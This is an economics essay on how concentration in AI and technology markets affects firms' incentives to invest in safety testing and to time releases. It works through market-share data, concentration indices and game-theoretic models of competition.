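# Market Structure and the Provision of Safety in Concentrated Technology Sectors

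## Safety as a product feature and as an external cost

Market structure is the number and relative size of the firms in a market, and how easily new firms can enter. Economists have mostly studied its effect on prices and output. In artificial intelligence it also affects safety, because a few companies build the most capable models and a few online platforms control much of what people read and watch. These companies decide how long to test a product before release, which uses to block and how much to spend on finding faults, and most of them make these decisions while facing close competition.

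Writers on AI policy disagree about whether AI would be safer with one developer, a few or many. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper that weighs corporate, national and joint projects, argues that training the most advanced models at one site, with several decision-makers in charge, would likely be safer and less prone to misuse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western efforts to build human-level AI, reaches the opposite best guess, though with great uncertainty, because a single project would hold so much power. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "safety" covers harms that affect a firm's profits in quite different ways.

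### Visible harms, hidden harms and external costs

Some harms are visible to the buyer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a model that does this less often. Safety is then a product feature, and developers compete on it as they do on speed or price.

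Other harms fall on buyers who cannot judge them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines mix safely usually cannot check the answer, and may never connect feeling ill afterwards with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Suppose one developer tests thoroughly, another does not, and buyers cannot tell the two products apart. Buyers will pay the same for both. The careful developer has higher costs and no more revenue, so testing lowers its profit even if every buyer would have paid extra for the safer product. Outside testing, warranties or a long track record can fix this by giving buyers the information they lack. Forethought's hope that rivals might compete to be safer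 likewise depends on customers wanting safety and being able to tell which product is safer.

An external cost, or externality, is a harm that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price does not reflect it. Bengio and colleagues mention AI systems that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent. The buyer gets what he wanted, and the victim has no dealings with the developer. Better information for buyers does not prevent this harm, because a buyer who knows what the model can do may choose it for that reason.

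The boundaries between these kinds of harm are not sharp, and one product can cause all of them at once. Free platforms are hard to classify. Advertisers fund them, so harm to users reduces the platform's revenue only if those users leave or spend less time there.

### A test that no firm runs

Suppose a developer can run a safety test that costs 10 and prevents faults that would cause harm worth 6 to buyers and 30 to other people. The test is worth running for society as a whole, because it prevents 36 of harm at a cost of 10. But even if buyers know exactly what the test does for them and the developer can charge them for all of it, the developer collects only 6 more. It would lose 4 by running the test, so it doesn't run it.

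With these figures, a monopolist skips the safety measure, and so does a firm with many competitors. Competition pushes firms to provide what buyers will pay for, and here buyers will pay only 6. The example also assumes that a firm can charge customers for everything they gain, which firms seldom can. In Tsoy's model, a provider may underinvest in safety for that reason.

The firm would decide differently if it bore enough of the 30 in harm to others. If courts made it pay a share *s* of that harm, it would run the test once 6 + 30*s* exceeded 10, which happens when *s* is above about 13 percent. That share is small, but a court would first have to find the firm responsible, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that developers, application builders and users share the responsibility. In theory, the people at risk could pay the firm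 5 to run the test, which would cover its loss and spare them 30. In practice, they are scattered, they do not know one another, and most learn that they are victims only after the harm occurs. A common rule, which binds every competitor at once, avoids both problems if someone can enforce it and has picked the right test.

Monopoly can unintentionally reduce external costs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, observe that a monopolist tends to sell less at a higher price, which is a benefit if the product harms outsiders. If sales fall by a third and the harm falls in proportion, an external cost of 30 falls to 20. The product is no safer, though, and some people who would have gained from it go without.

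### Concentration, market power and entry

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To compute it, as the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page explains, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. For four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

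Squaring gives larger firms extra weight, so the leader accounts for more than half of that total. Four equal firms would give 2,500, and a single firm gives the maximum of 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the rules American agencies use to review mergers, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. A merger of the two smallest firms in the example would add 400. For AI, the answer depends heavily on what one counts as the market.

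Market power is a firm's ability to raise its price or lower its quality without losing most of its customers. It often comes with a large market share, but it also depends on how easily customers can leave. A firm with 80 percent of sales has little market power if its customers could switch in an afternoon and are willing to. Even a 10 percent share can come with some market power when customers have built their own software around the firm's model and would need months to rebuild it.

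A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. The legal scholar Richard Posner, in *Natural Monopoly and Its Regulation* (1999), stresses that the term describes demand and technology, not the current number of sellers. Suppose that training a model costs 100, serving each customer costs 1, and there are 100 customers. One firm can supply them all for 200, or 2 each. Two firms that each train a model and split the customers spend 300 between them, or 3 each. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly because training is so expensive and running the finished model is cheap by comparison. The calculation covers only the costs that firms pay, so it leaves out any benefit from the extra 100 spent on training, such as faults that a second developer's engineers might catch after the first developer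 missed them.

Even a natural monopolist may have to behave well if its market is contestable, meaning that the threat of entry disciplines the firms already there, however few they are. In the ideal case described by Baumol (1982) in *Contestable Markets*, newcomers can enter on equal terms and leave without losing what they invested. If the incumbent overcharges, a newcomer can undercut it, take the profit and leave before prices change, so the incumbent keeps its prices down. Baumol was clear that real markets are rarely, if ever, like this. The main obstacle is sunk costs, the money a firm cannot get back when it leaves. Baumol and Lee (1991), in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, concede that even passenger airlines turned out less contestable than people had believed when the United States deregulated them. An airline can at least fly its planes elsewhere, while a developer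 whose model fails can rent out its chips but cannot recover what it spent on salaries and electricity for the training run.

Easy entry can also make safety harder to provide. Baumol argues that any unnecessary cost invites an entrant who avoids it. For buyers, the test in the example is such a cost, since it adds 10 to the price and is worth 6 to them. If a conscientious firm runs the test anyway, a newcomer can skip it and offer buyers a deal that is better by 4. The easier entry is, the sooner that newcomer arrives. Contestability therefore protects buyers whether or not outsiders bear the cost.

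### How concentration could raise or lower safety

Concentration could raise safety in several ways. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 10 and prevents 6 of harm to its buyers. The test costs about the same however many customers a model has, so a firm with twice the buyers would prevent 12 of harm to them and would run it. A firm with market power also has profits to spend on safety beyond what its buyers demand. It keeps more of the benefit of its own safety research, much of which spills over to others when there are several developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives this spillover as a reason why firms do too little safety research. A dominant firm also has more reputation to lose, since it would lose the most sales if an accident frightened people away from AI in general. It has less fear of being overtaken, too. If 7 of the test's cost of 10 is sales lost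 to a rival who releases first, then without the rival the test costs only 3, and the 6 of benefit to buyers covers it. Several firms may instead race to the bottom, each cutting safety to keep up although all would prefer that none did. Finally, concentration leaves public authorities with fewer firms to supervise, a point that Vipra and Korinek attribute to AI safety researchers.

However, customers of a dominant firm may be unable to switch. Vipra and Korinek expect such a firm to invest less in quality, because its customers will put up with more. The profits that could pay for safety could also pay for larger training runs, and so for more powerful models sooner. Widespread reliance on one model also creates a single point of failure, because a flaw in it would affect hospitals, banks and schools at the same time. More developers would reduce this risk only to the extent that their models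 differ, and Bengio and colleagues warn that separately built models can share weaknesses. A very large firm can also lobby hard, and it employs many of the people who understand the technology. This makes regulatory capture more likely, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, and weakens the argument that a few firms are easier to supervise. Forethought adds that a sole developer would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose its malpractice, and the essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects would relieve much of the worry about a single dominant one.

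Large profits show that a firm could afford the test, but the monopolist in the original example could afford it too and still had no reason to run it. The fear of being overtaken is a stronger consideration because it changes what the test costs. Firm size is also a stronger consideration, because it changes the total amount buyers will pay. Evidence is needed to determine how much either matters in practice.

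### Manipulation, discrimination and disenfranchisement

Three harms to people as citizens and decision-makers are especially hard for customers to correct by taking their business elsewhere.

Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or ignorance, against that person's own interests or considered judgment. For example, a shopping site may show a countdown clock that restarts whenever the page reloads. Shoppers who see through the clock can leave, but those who believe it buy in a hurry and may be pleased with the bargain. The customers who most need to switch sellers therefore see the least reason to do so. Because the trick increases sales, it also puts honest rivals at a disadvantage. Manipulation is mostly a hidden harm to the customer, but it becomes an external cost when a manipulated person goes on to harm others, for example by passing on a false rumor.

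Discrimination is worse treatment or outcomes for people because of a protected trait such as race or sex, whether intended or not. For example, an employer might buy software to rank job applications, and the software might score a woman below a man with the same record. The employer is the customer. The applicant did not choose the software, probably never learns her score, and cannot switch to another product. Competition can correct this discrimination where the employer's mistake is costly and someone notices it. As economists have long argued, an employer who turns away good workers loses money, and a rival can hire them and prosper. But competition does not help where the employer saves money by treating a trait as a rough guide to, say, who is likely to take parental leave, and it works badly where the rivals have all bought the same software.

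Disenfranchisement is the loss of a practical say in collective decisions, by being kept from voting, misled about it, or subjected to private power that answers to no electorate. A chatbot that gives a resident the wrong voter registration deadline disenfranchises her if she relies on it. By the time she finds out, it is too late for that election. Changing chatbots does not restore her vote, and a single lost vote is a weak reason to give up a product she otherwise likes. Private power is even harder to escape. If one platform carries most of a town's news, a resident who quits it is still outvoted by neighbors who see the news it selects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises the same difficulty on the largest scale, because past a certain stage of development a private company would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity. If there were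 five such companies instead of one, each would have less power and customers could choose among them, but people who bought from none of them would still have no vote.

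## Market data on the concentration of frontier AI

The number of companies with market power depends on which part of the industry one counts. One firm designs the chips that run a chatbot, another often owns the data center that houses them, and a third trains the model. Chip design is close to a monopoly. Cloud computing, the renting out of computing power, has three large firms and many small ones. Between four and eight model developers compete seriously, and they overtake one another every few months. The figures vary a lot in quality and are weakest for model developers, which make the decisions about testing and release but publish little.

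### Chips and computing power

Nvidia designs most of the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90 percent in 2023. The law article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024) gives a range of 80 to 95 percent for GPUs used in AI. Even an 80 percent share means a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 6,400, far above the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market. There is even less choice further up the supply chain, where one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's chips and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the smallest chips.

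GPU sales figures omit the chips that large technology companies design for themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Google held more of it than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips of its own design. Nvidia therefore has more competition than its share of GPU sales suggests, but mainly from firms big enough to develop a rival chip.

Ownership of the chips is less concentrated than their design, but it is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Five equal shares would contribute about 1,010 to the index, but Google owns more than the others, so their actual contribution is higher. These numbers are rough because chipmakers seldom publish exact sales, and Epoch AI has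 to estimate those of Nvidia and AMD from revenue. It also counts every chip that Google designs as Google's, which will become inaccurate once outside customers such as Anthropic buy them.

Much of this capacity is for rent, so the companies that own chips are not always the ones using them. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively finds that they use less than half of the world's AI computing power, but that OpenAI and Anthropic may raise their shares quickly over the next few years.

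### Cloud computing

Cloud computing is the one layer with a nearly complete set of current shares. The market research firm Synergy Research Group measures what businesses spend on renting computing infrastructure, and Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives its results for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26 percent, Microsoft 19, Google 16, Oracle and Alibaba 4 each, and SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, 3. Three firms, Anthropic among them, had 2 percent each, and another twelve had about 1. The index is therefore:

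26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,358

Firms too small to list would add at most 10 points. The total is well below 1,800 and probably falling. The three leaders had shares of 29, 20 and 13 percent in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which contributed 1,410 points, compared with 1,293 now.

However, Synergy counts all cloud services, from payroll databases to AI training, and excludes the computing power that companies keep for themselves. Meta, one of the four largest owners of AI chips, is not on the list. A worldwide index also may not show how hard it is for a particular customer to switch providers. Narechania and Sitaraman cite businesses that would not find a 20 percent discount worth the trouble of switching.

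### Models, chatbots and business use

For models, the latest market shares good enough for a rough concentration index date from the end of 2023. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. If these are three separate firms, they contribute 2,470 to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's model, and if the two count as one seller, the figure is 4,810. The remaining 24 percent of spending could add at most 576, so the index depends mostly on whether OpenAI and Microsoft are treated as independent.

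The OECD notes that data on current market shares are difficult to obtain, and revenue is a poor substitute. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) explains that the $70 billion figure circulating in September was higher because it counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does in its accounts. The two companies' published figures can't be compared without correcting for this difference.

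There is better evidence on consumer chatbots. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million people. In April 2026, about 2.9 percent of American consumers paid for a major AI service, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Only 20 to 45 percent of customers remained with their provider after a year, depending on the provider, and switching rose around major model releases. In the paper's estimated model of supply and demand, customers react strongly to price and care much more about having an AI service than about which company provides it. That would leave each provider with little market power over its paying customers. However, some of those who left may have stopped paying for AI altogether, and card data exclude people who use a chatbot for free or through an employer.

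There is less evidence on business use. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper that uses firm-level data, finds no significant rise in market power where firms adopted older, non-generative kinds of AI. Sales tend to be more concentrated where a few firms do most of the AI innovation, and markups, the gap between price and cost, have grown faster at firms with AI patents. These are correlations, and firms may patent more because they are already successful.

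### Why the model market might concentrate

One reason to expect fewer developers is that training a model has a high fixed cost, while running it costs little. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for frontier models roughly tripled every year for fifteen years, and they put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million.

Whether this drives firms out depends on how fast the market grows. Suppose that each year all developers together earn *M* after paying to run their models, and staying at the frontier costs each of them *F*. Then at most *M*/*F* of them can break even. If *F* triples in a year and *M* only doubles, that number falls by a third. Korinek and Vipra say they do not know which will grow faster.

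User data could also widen a lead. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the first company to release a product can learn from real customers before its rivals, improve the product, and so attract more customers. Korinek and Vipra think this effect matters less for AI than for social media, where people join because others have joined. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans in which lagging firms can narrow the gap if additional data soon stops helping.

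They also describe a feedback loop that social media never had. A developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster, which extends its lead unless further progress gets harder quickly enough to cancel the gain. When they wrote, Google had just announced that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Writing code is only one part of research, so these percentages could greatly overstate the strength of the loop.

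Finally, cloud firms have ties to developers. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while also developing competing models. Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic. A cloud firm in this position can favor its own models or withhold computing power from a developer. Korinek and Vipra add that such ties can also lower prices, because an integrated firm does not charge itself a markup at every stage. Narechania and Sitaraman are more worried, and want utility-style rules set in advance. They think freely available models will not solve the problem, because anyone who runs such a model at scale still has to rent the chips.

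### The reply from fast followers

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that training the best model is very expensive, but argue that training one nearly as good some months later is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a better model, for a little over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy what DeepSeek did.

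Rivals can follow the leading developer cheaply, partly because training methods improve. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that waits six months saves about 40 percent. It can save much more by accepting a slightly worse model. In early measurements on language models, prediction error fell roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used in training. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore have about 12 percent more error (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). That difference may matter a great deal to a buyer with a hard problem, but many buyers will accept it for a much lower price.

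Goldstein and Salib also argue that the fixed cost is small relative to the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for running ChatGPT and more than $10 billion in revenue. This doesn't quite establish their title's claim, because a single firm would still be cheaper. It would spend $6 billion, while two firms splitting the same customers would spend $7 billion in total. Even so, the figures suggest that the market has room for a second firm.

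Even that depends on treating one training run as the whole fixed cost. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But if a developer has to repeat that research every year to keep up, it is a fixed cost of staying at the frontier, and it is well over $1 billion.

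Goldstein and Salib's argument about user data is more convincing. Narechania and Sitaraman had listed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, among the methods that favor the company with the most users. Goldstein and Salib expect the opposite because developers now have models attempt mathematics or programming problems inside environments that engineers have built. A program checks the answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. A new company can build such environments before it has any customers. They concede that user data could become important again if models have to learn physical trades by guiding people through real jobs.

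They also expect differences in taste to leave room for several firms, since some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. Egan and colleagues' results suggest instead that customers increasingly regard the services as interchangeable. This is good for buyers now, but fewer sellers may survive, because firms with near-identical products tend to push the price down toward the cost of running the model, and then none of them recovers what it spent on training.

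Goldstein and Salib's argument is about training costs and user data in one layer. They deliberately leave out the ties between layers, and they agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models. Their argument also does not depend on any answer to the question of the research loop.

### How the predictions have fared

Followers have kept up so far. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. That model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used general benchmark scores. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind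 on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap of six to seven months. Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months has held up well, at least for released models. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research could be further ahead than these comparisons suggest, and Korinek and Vipra's research loop would begin with such a developer.

The cost of using AI has also fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This decline limits how long a leader can charge high prices for any particular ability, though the estimate does not measure what a newcomer must spend on training. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year.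 The OECD tracks the whole market, while Epoch AI measures the cost of reaching a fixed score, which increasingly cheap models can achieve. Customers' bills may still rise because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more text per task than chatbots do.

Developers have entered the market quickly. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. A stricter count includes only developers with a model that no rival beats on both price and quality, and that number rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Few stay in this group for more than a few months at a time. Korinek and Vipra's 2023 draft described a market with one clear leader, but they had to revise it because by November 2024 sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

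Some developers have also exited. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in a deal that included $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important role in all three.

The model market has therefore behaved much as Goldstein and Salib would predict. The forecast of later concentration is harder to test, because a market that is going to concentrate could look exactly like this one beforehand. Korinek and Vipra note that many online platforms also went through years of entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few in control.

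### Two readings of the same evidence

The OECD describes the market for AI models as highly oligopolistic but contested, and expects the risks to competition across the industry to intensify. It points to scarce chips, the advantages of moving first, and firms that own several layers of the industry. It also worries that developers may give only selected customers access to their most capable models, which would favor large incumbents. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), written for the European think tank cep, raises similar concerns and describes computing power as the main bottleneck.

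CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026) finds much less cause for concern, concluding that the evidence is consistent with effective competition and that vigilance is better than broad, pre-emptive regulation. The consultancy RBB Economics prepared it for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association of technology firms whose members have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The same consultancy had reached a similar view of Asian and Pacific markets in CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026). Goldstein and Salib also cite a CCIA article for their claim that new firms have entered successfully, so that claim is not fully independent of CCIA's report.

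The funding is a reason to check the facts against other sources, which mostly agree about models. The OECD also finds falling prices and frequent changes of leader. CCIA's other headline finding, that startups capture most new revenue from applications, is compatible with concentration among model and chip suppliers, because those startups still need models and chips. The main disagreement is over how much weight to give current competition in one layer relative to bottlenecks in the others.

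### What falling prices leave out

Falling prices are decent evidence of rivalry. Some of the fall comes from cheaper computing and better methods, which would lead even a monopolist to charge less. But a firm without serious competitors would have had little reason to move as quickly as OpenAI did. Korinek and Vipra note that it repeatedly released an update shortly after a competitor took first place in a public ranking, and that it cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months.

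These figures exclude external costs. The OECD adjusts prices for quality, which it measures by scores on common performance benchmarks. Suppose a developer that charges 100 drops the safety test from the earlier example, which costs 10, and lowers its price to 90. If its benchmark scores stay the same, its quality-adjusted price falls by 10 percent, although outsiders now suffer 30 more in harm. The quality-adjusted price would fall by the same amount if another developer kept the test and reached 90 with a better algorithm.

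Cheaper models also get more use. If halving the price triples use and the harm per use stays the same, total harm to outsiders triples, whereas a monopolist harms fewer outsiders by selling less. When one developer blocks a dangerous use of its model, the block protects outsiders only until a fast follower releases an equally capable model without it, which at present could take as little as three to seven months.

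## Models of product safety and release timing

Prices and market shares show how hard developers compete, but not whether competition makes them test more or less. Economists can study that question by adding a rival to a model and holding everything else fixed, but their results differ. In one recent model, competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated. In another, two rivals both release a product that each would have preferred to test first.

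### Quality and the marginal buyer

Michael Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, asked what quality a monopolist chooses when it charges every buyer the same price. The firm can't charge more than its least eager buyer will pay without losing that buyer. A safety feature therefore raises the price only by what it is worth to this marginal buyer, however much other buyers value it.

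Suppose 50 hospitals would each pay 30 for a model and 50 hobbyists would each pay 20. The developer earns most by charging everyone 20. A safety feature would cost 400 in total and be worth 8 to each hospital and 2 to each hobbyist, for a total value of 500. But the developer can raise its price only to 22 without losing the hobbyists. That increase would bring in 200, less than the feature costs, so the developer leaves it out.

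A developer can also provide too much safety. Suppose 50 clinics would pay only 20 for the model because they fear accidents, and value the safety feature at 8, while 50 software firms would pay 30 for the model and value the feature at 2. With the feature, the developer can raise the price from 20 to 28 and still sell to all 100 buyers, which brings in an extra 800. It would add the feature even at a cost of 600, although the feature is worth only 500 to buyers.

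Monopoly quality can be too low or too high, depending on how the marginal buyer's valuation of quality differs from the average buyer's. The same problem arises on a smaller scale among rivals that each have some market power. Spence also showed that a price cap pushes quality down, because a firm that cannot raise its price gains from better quality only through extra sales and earns nothing more from people who would have bought anyway.

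### Reputation and the price of honesty

In Spence's model, buyers can see quality before they pay. Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) considers buyers who discover quality only after paying and can punish a bad seller only by not coming back. That threat works if the seller earns a large enough margin on future sales to want to keep them.

Take a safety test that costs 10 a year, an interest rate of 10 percent, and buyers who notice a skipped test after *T* years and then leave for good. A cheating seller saves 10 a year until then and loses its margin forever after. Honesty pays if the yearly margin is at least

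10 × (1.1^*T* − 1)

If buyers notice a cut in safety after one year, a margin of 1 a year above costs is enough to deter the seller from making it. If they take five years to notice, the margin must be 6.1 a year, and if they never notice, no margin is enough. A seller whose price only just covers its costs loses no profit even if buyers notice quickly.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explained why competition need not eliminate that margin. Buyers don't trust a new seller, so it has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until it has a reputation. The later margin repays that early loss, and many firms can compete on these terms. A minimum standard lowers the margin needed to keep sellers honest. If the law required a simpler test costing 4, a seller that cheated could save only 6 a year, and if the cheating were discovered after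 one year, the necessary margin would fall from 1 to 0.6.

This theory fits frontier developers awkwardly. OpenAI is losing money, so it has no current profit margin to protect. It may still protect its reputation for the profits it expects later, but a developer that doubts it will survive until then has less reason to do so. Concern for reputation with customers also discourages only the harms that customers notice and care about.

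### Safety spending along the supply chain

In Tsoy's model, the firms that deal with the public are not the ones that train the AI. One provider sells access to its model to several competing clients, such as the travel agencies in the earlier example. Accidents cost the clients money, through lost reputation or fines, and more safety data makes accidents rarer. The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect for its model.
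2. It bargains with each client separately over the fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety data to add for its own use.
4. The clients decide how much to sell.

Each side looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game from the last stage backwards. A client's cost per sale is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the client's own data, *n* is the provider's, *b* is the size of the accident costs that data can prevent, and *a* is every other cost. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that general data suits a client's work less well than its own. With ρ at one half, 10,000 items from the provider have the same effect as 100 from the client. The exponent β sets how fast accident costs fall as data grows. With β at one half, a client must quadruple its data to halve the accident cost.

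Tsoy compares the outcome with a joint-profit benchmark, in which the firms maximize their total profit. The clients generally invest more than they would under this benchmark. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those captured sales are a gain for the client but only a transfer within the industry. In Tsoy's formulas, a client values a cut in its own costs at (2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ) times what the cut is worth to the industry, where *m* is the number of clients and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five clients and γ at one half, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each client then aims for about 1.5 times the benchmark amount of data.

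Total safety in the model tends to fall as the first few competing clients enter, and rises once there are enough of them for the provider to contribute most of the safety effort. As rivals enter, each client sells less and therefore saves less from reducing accidents. With the same figures, going from two clients to five lowers each client's target by about 17 percent. The benchmark falls even faster, so the gap between the target and the benchmark widens. The provider contributes more as clients enter, because its data helps all of them at once.

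The provider may still invest too little, because the clients keep part of the gain. It pays for its data before bargaining starts, and if it has half the bargaining power, it collects half the surplus in fees. The clients would together pay more, but each negotiates alone. With flat subscription fees and ρ at one half, the provider gathers only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the clients are adding data of their own. The clients then make up the difference, so the shortfall wastes money without making the product less safe. It reduces safety only when the provider gathers all the data. Even then, there may be no shortfall, because clients that are overeager for safety also pay the provider more for it. In the five-client example, a provider gathering all the data falls below the joint-profit level only if it keeps less than about 43 percent of the gain.

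Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers and expects investment to stay the same and fees to fall. That looks too optimistic because, in the main model, a provider's reward for safety grows with the number of clients it serves. Two providers that split ten clients would each have about half as much reason to invest.

The model covers frequent, relatively small errors whose rate falls smoothly with more data, and by design it excludes catastrophic risk. It also counts harm to the public only where clients pay for it, so clients who invest "too much" by the joint-profit benchmark may still invest too little from the public's point of view.

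### When one firm should release

In Tsoy's model, firms choose how much to spend on safety, but not when to release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study the release decision in *AI Safety and Competition*. They begin with a single developer whose technology is either safe or unsafe. A safe technology earns the developer a profit and gives users a consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay. An unsafe one causes an accident as soon as the developer releases it. The developer pays for part of the harm through liability, and the rest is an external cost.

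The developer's interests match society's when

external harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit

Suppose external harm is 80, liability 20, consumer surplus 40 and profit 10. External harm is then four times liability, and consumer surplus is four times profit. If *p* is the probability that the technology is unsafe, the developer gains from a one-time release when 10(1 − *p*) exceeds 20*p*, which means *p* is below one third. With all benefits and harm included, society gains when 50(1 − *p*) exceeds 100*p*, which gives the same threshold. The thresholds match because the developer ignores 80% of both the harm and the benefit.

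If consumer surplus is only 20, society's limit drops to about 23 percent while the developer's stays at 33 percent, so the developer releases too readily. If the surplus is 60, society's limit is 41 percent and the developer is too cautious.

The full model has two periods. The developer can release the technology at once, learn whether it is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't, or it can spend the first period on tests that catch an unsafe technology with some probability. Using the first set of figures, and assuming that tests catch 80 percent of unsafe technologies and both periods count equally, the developer releases at once if *p* is below 38 percent, tests first if it is between 38 and 71 percent, and abandons the technology above 71 percent. The limit for immediate release is higher than one third because release shows the developer whether the technology is safe in time to act on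 it in the second period. This holds only if withdrawing the product ends the harm, which is plausible for a hosted chatbot but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### What a rival changes

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. If both firms release in the same period, they split the market, the profit and the liability. If one releases early and its technology proves safe, it has a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half of the customers when the other arrives. The two technologies may also share faults, so an accident with one firm's product suggests that the other's may be unsafe too.

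Having a rival can lead a firm to release too early or too late, depending on the figures. In both examples below, the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. The whole market is worth a profit of 10 per period if they are safe and a liability of 20 if they are unsafe. In the first example, the chance that they are unsafe is 40 percent, tests are perfect, and a firm that releases early keeps 90 percent of the market. In the second, the chance is 45 percent, tests catch three quarters of unsafe technologies, and a firm that releases early keeps 60 percent. The entries are each firm's expected profit over the two periods.

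| Example | Both wait and test | One releases, one waits | Both release at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong first-mover advantage, perfect tests | 3.0 each | 3.4 for the early firm, 0.6 for the other | 2.0 each |
| Weak first-mover advantage, imperfect tests | 0.8 each | −0.2 for the early firm, 2.2 for the other | 1.0 each |

In the first example, each firm does better by releasing, whatever the other does: it earns 3.4 instead of 3.0 if the rival waits, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival releases. The result is a race to the bottom in which both release and earn 2.0, although each would have earned 3.0 if both had tested. In the second example, each firm does better by waiting. An early release would show whether both products are safe, but the firm that releases bears the liability while its rival learns the result for free. Both wait and earn a combined 1.6, although an early release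 by either would have raised the total to 2.0. If external harm is 80 and consumer surplus is 40, as before, society also loses in both cases.

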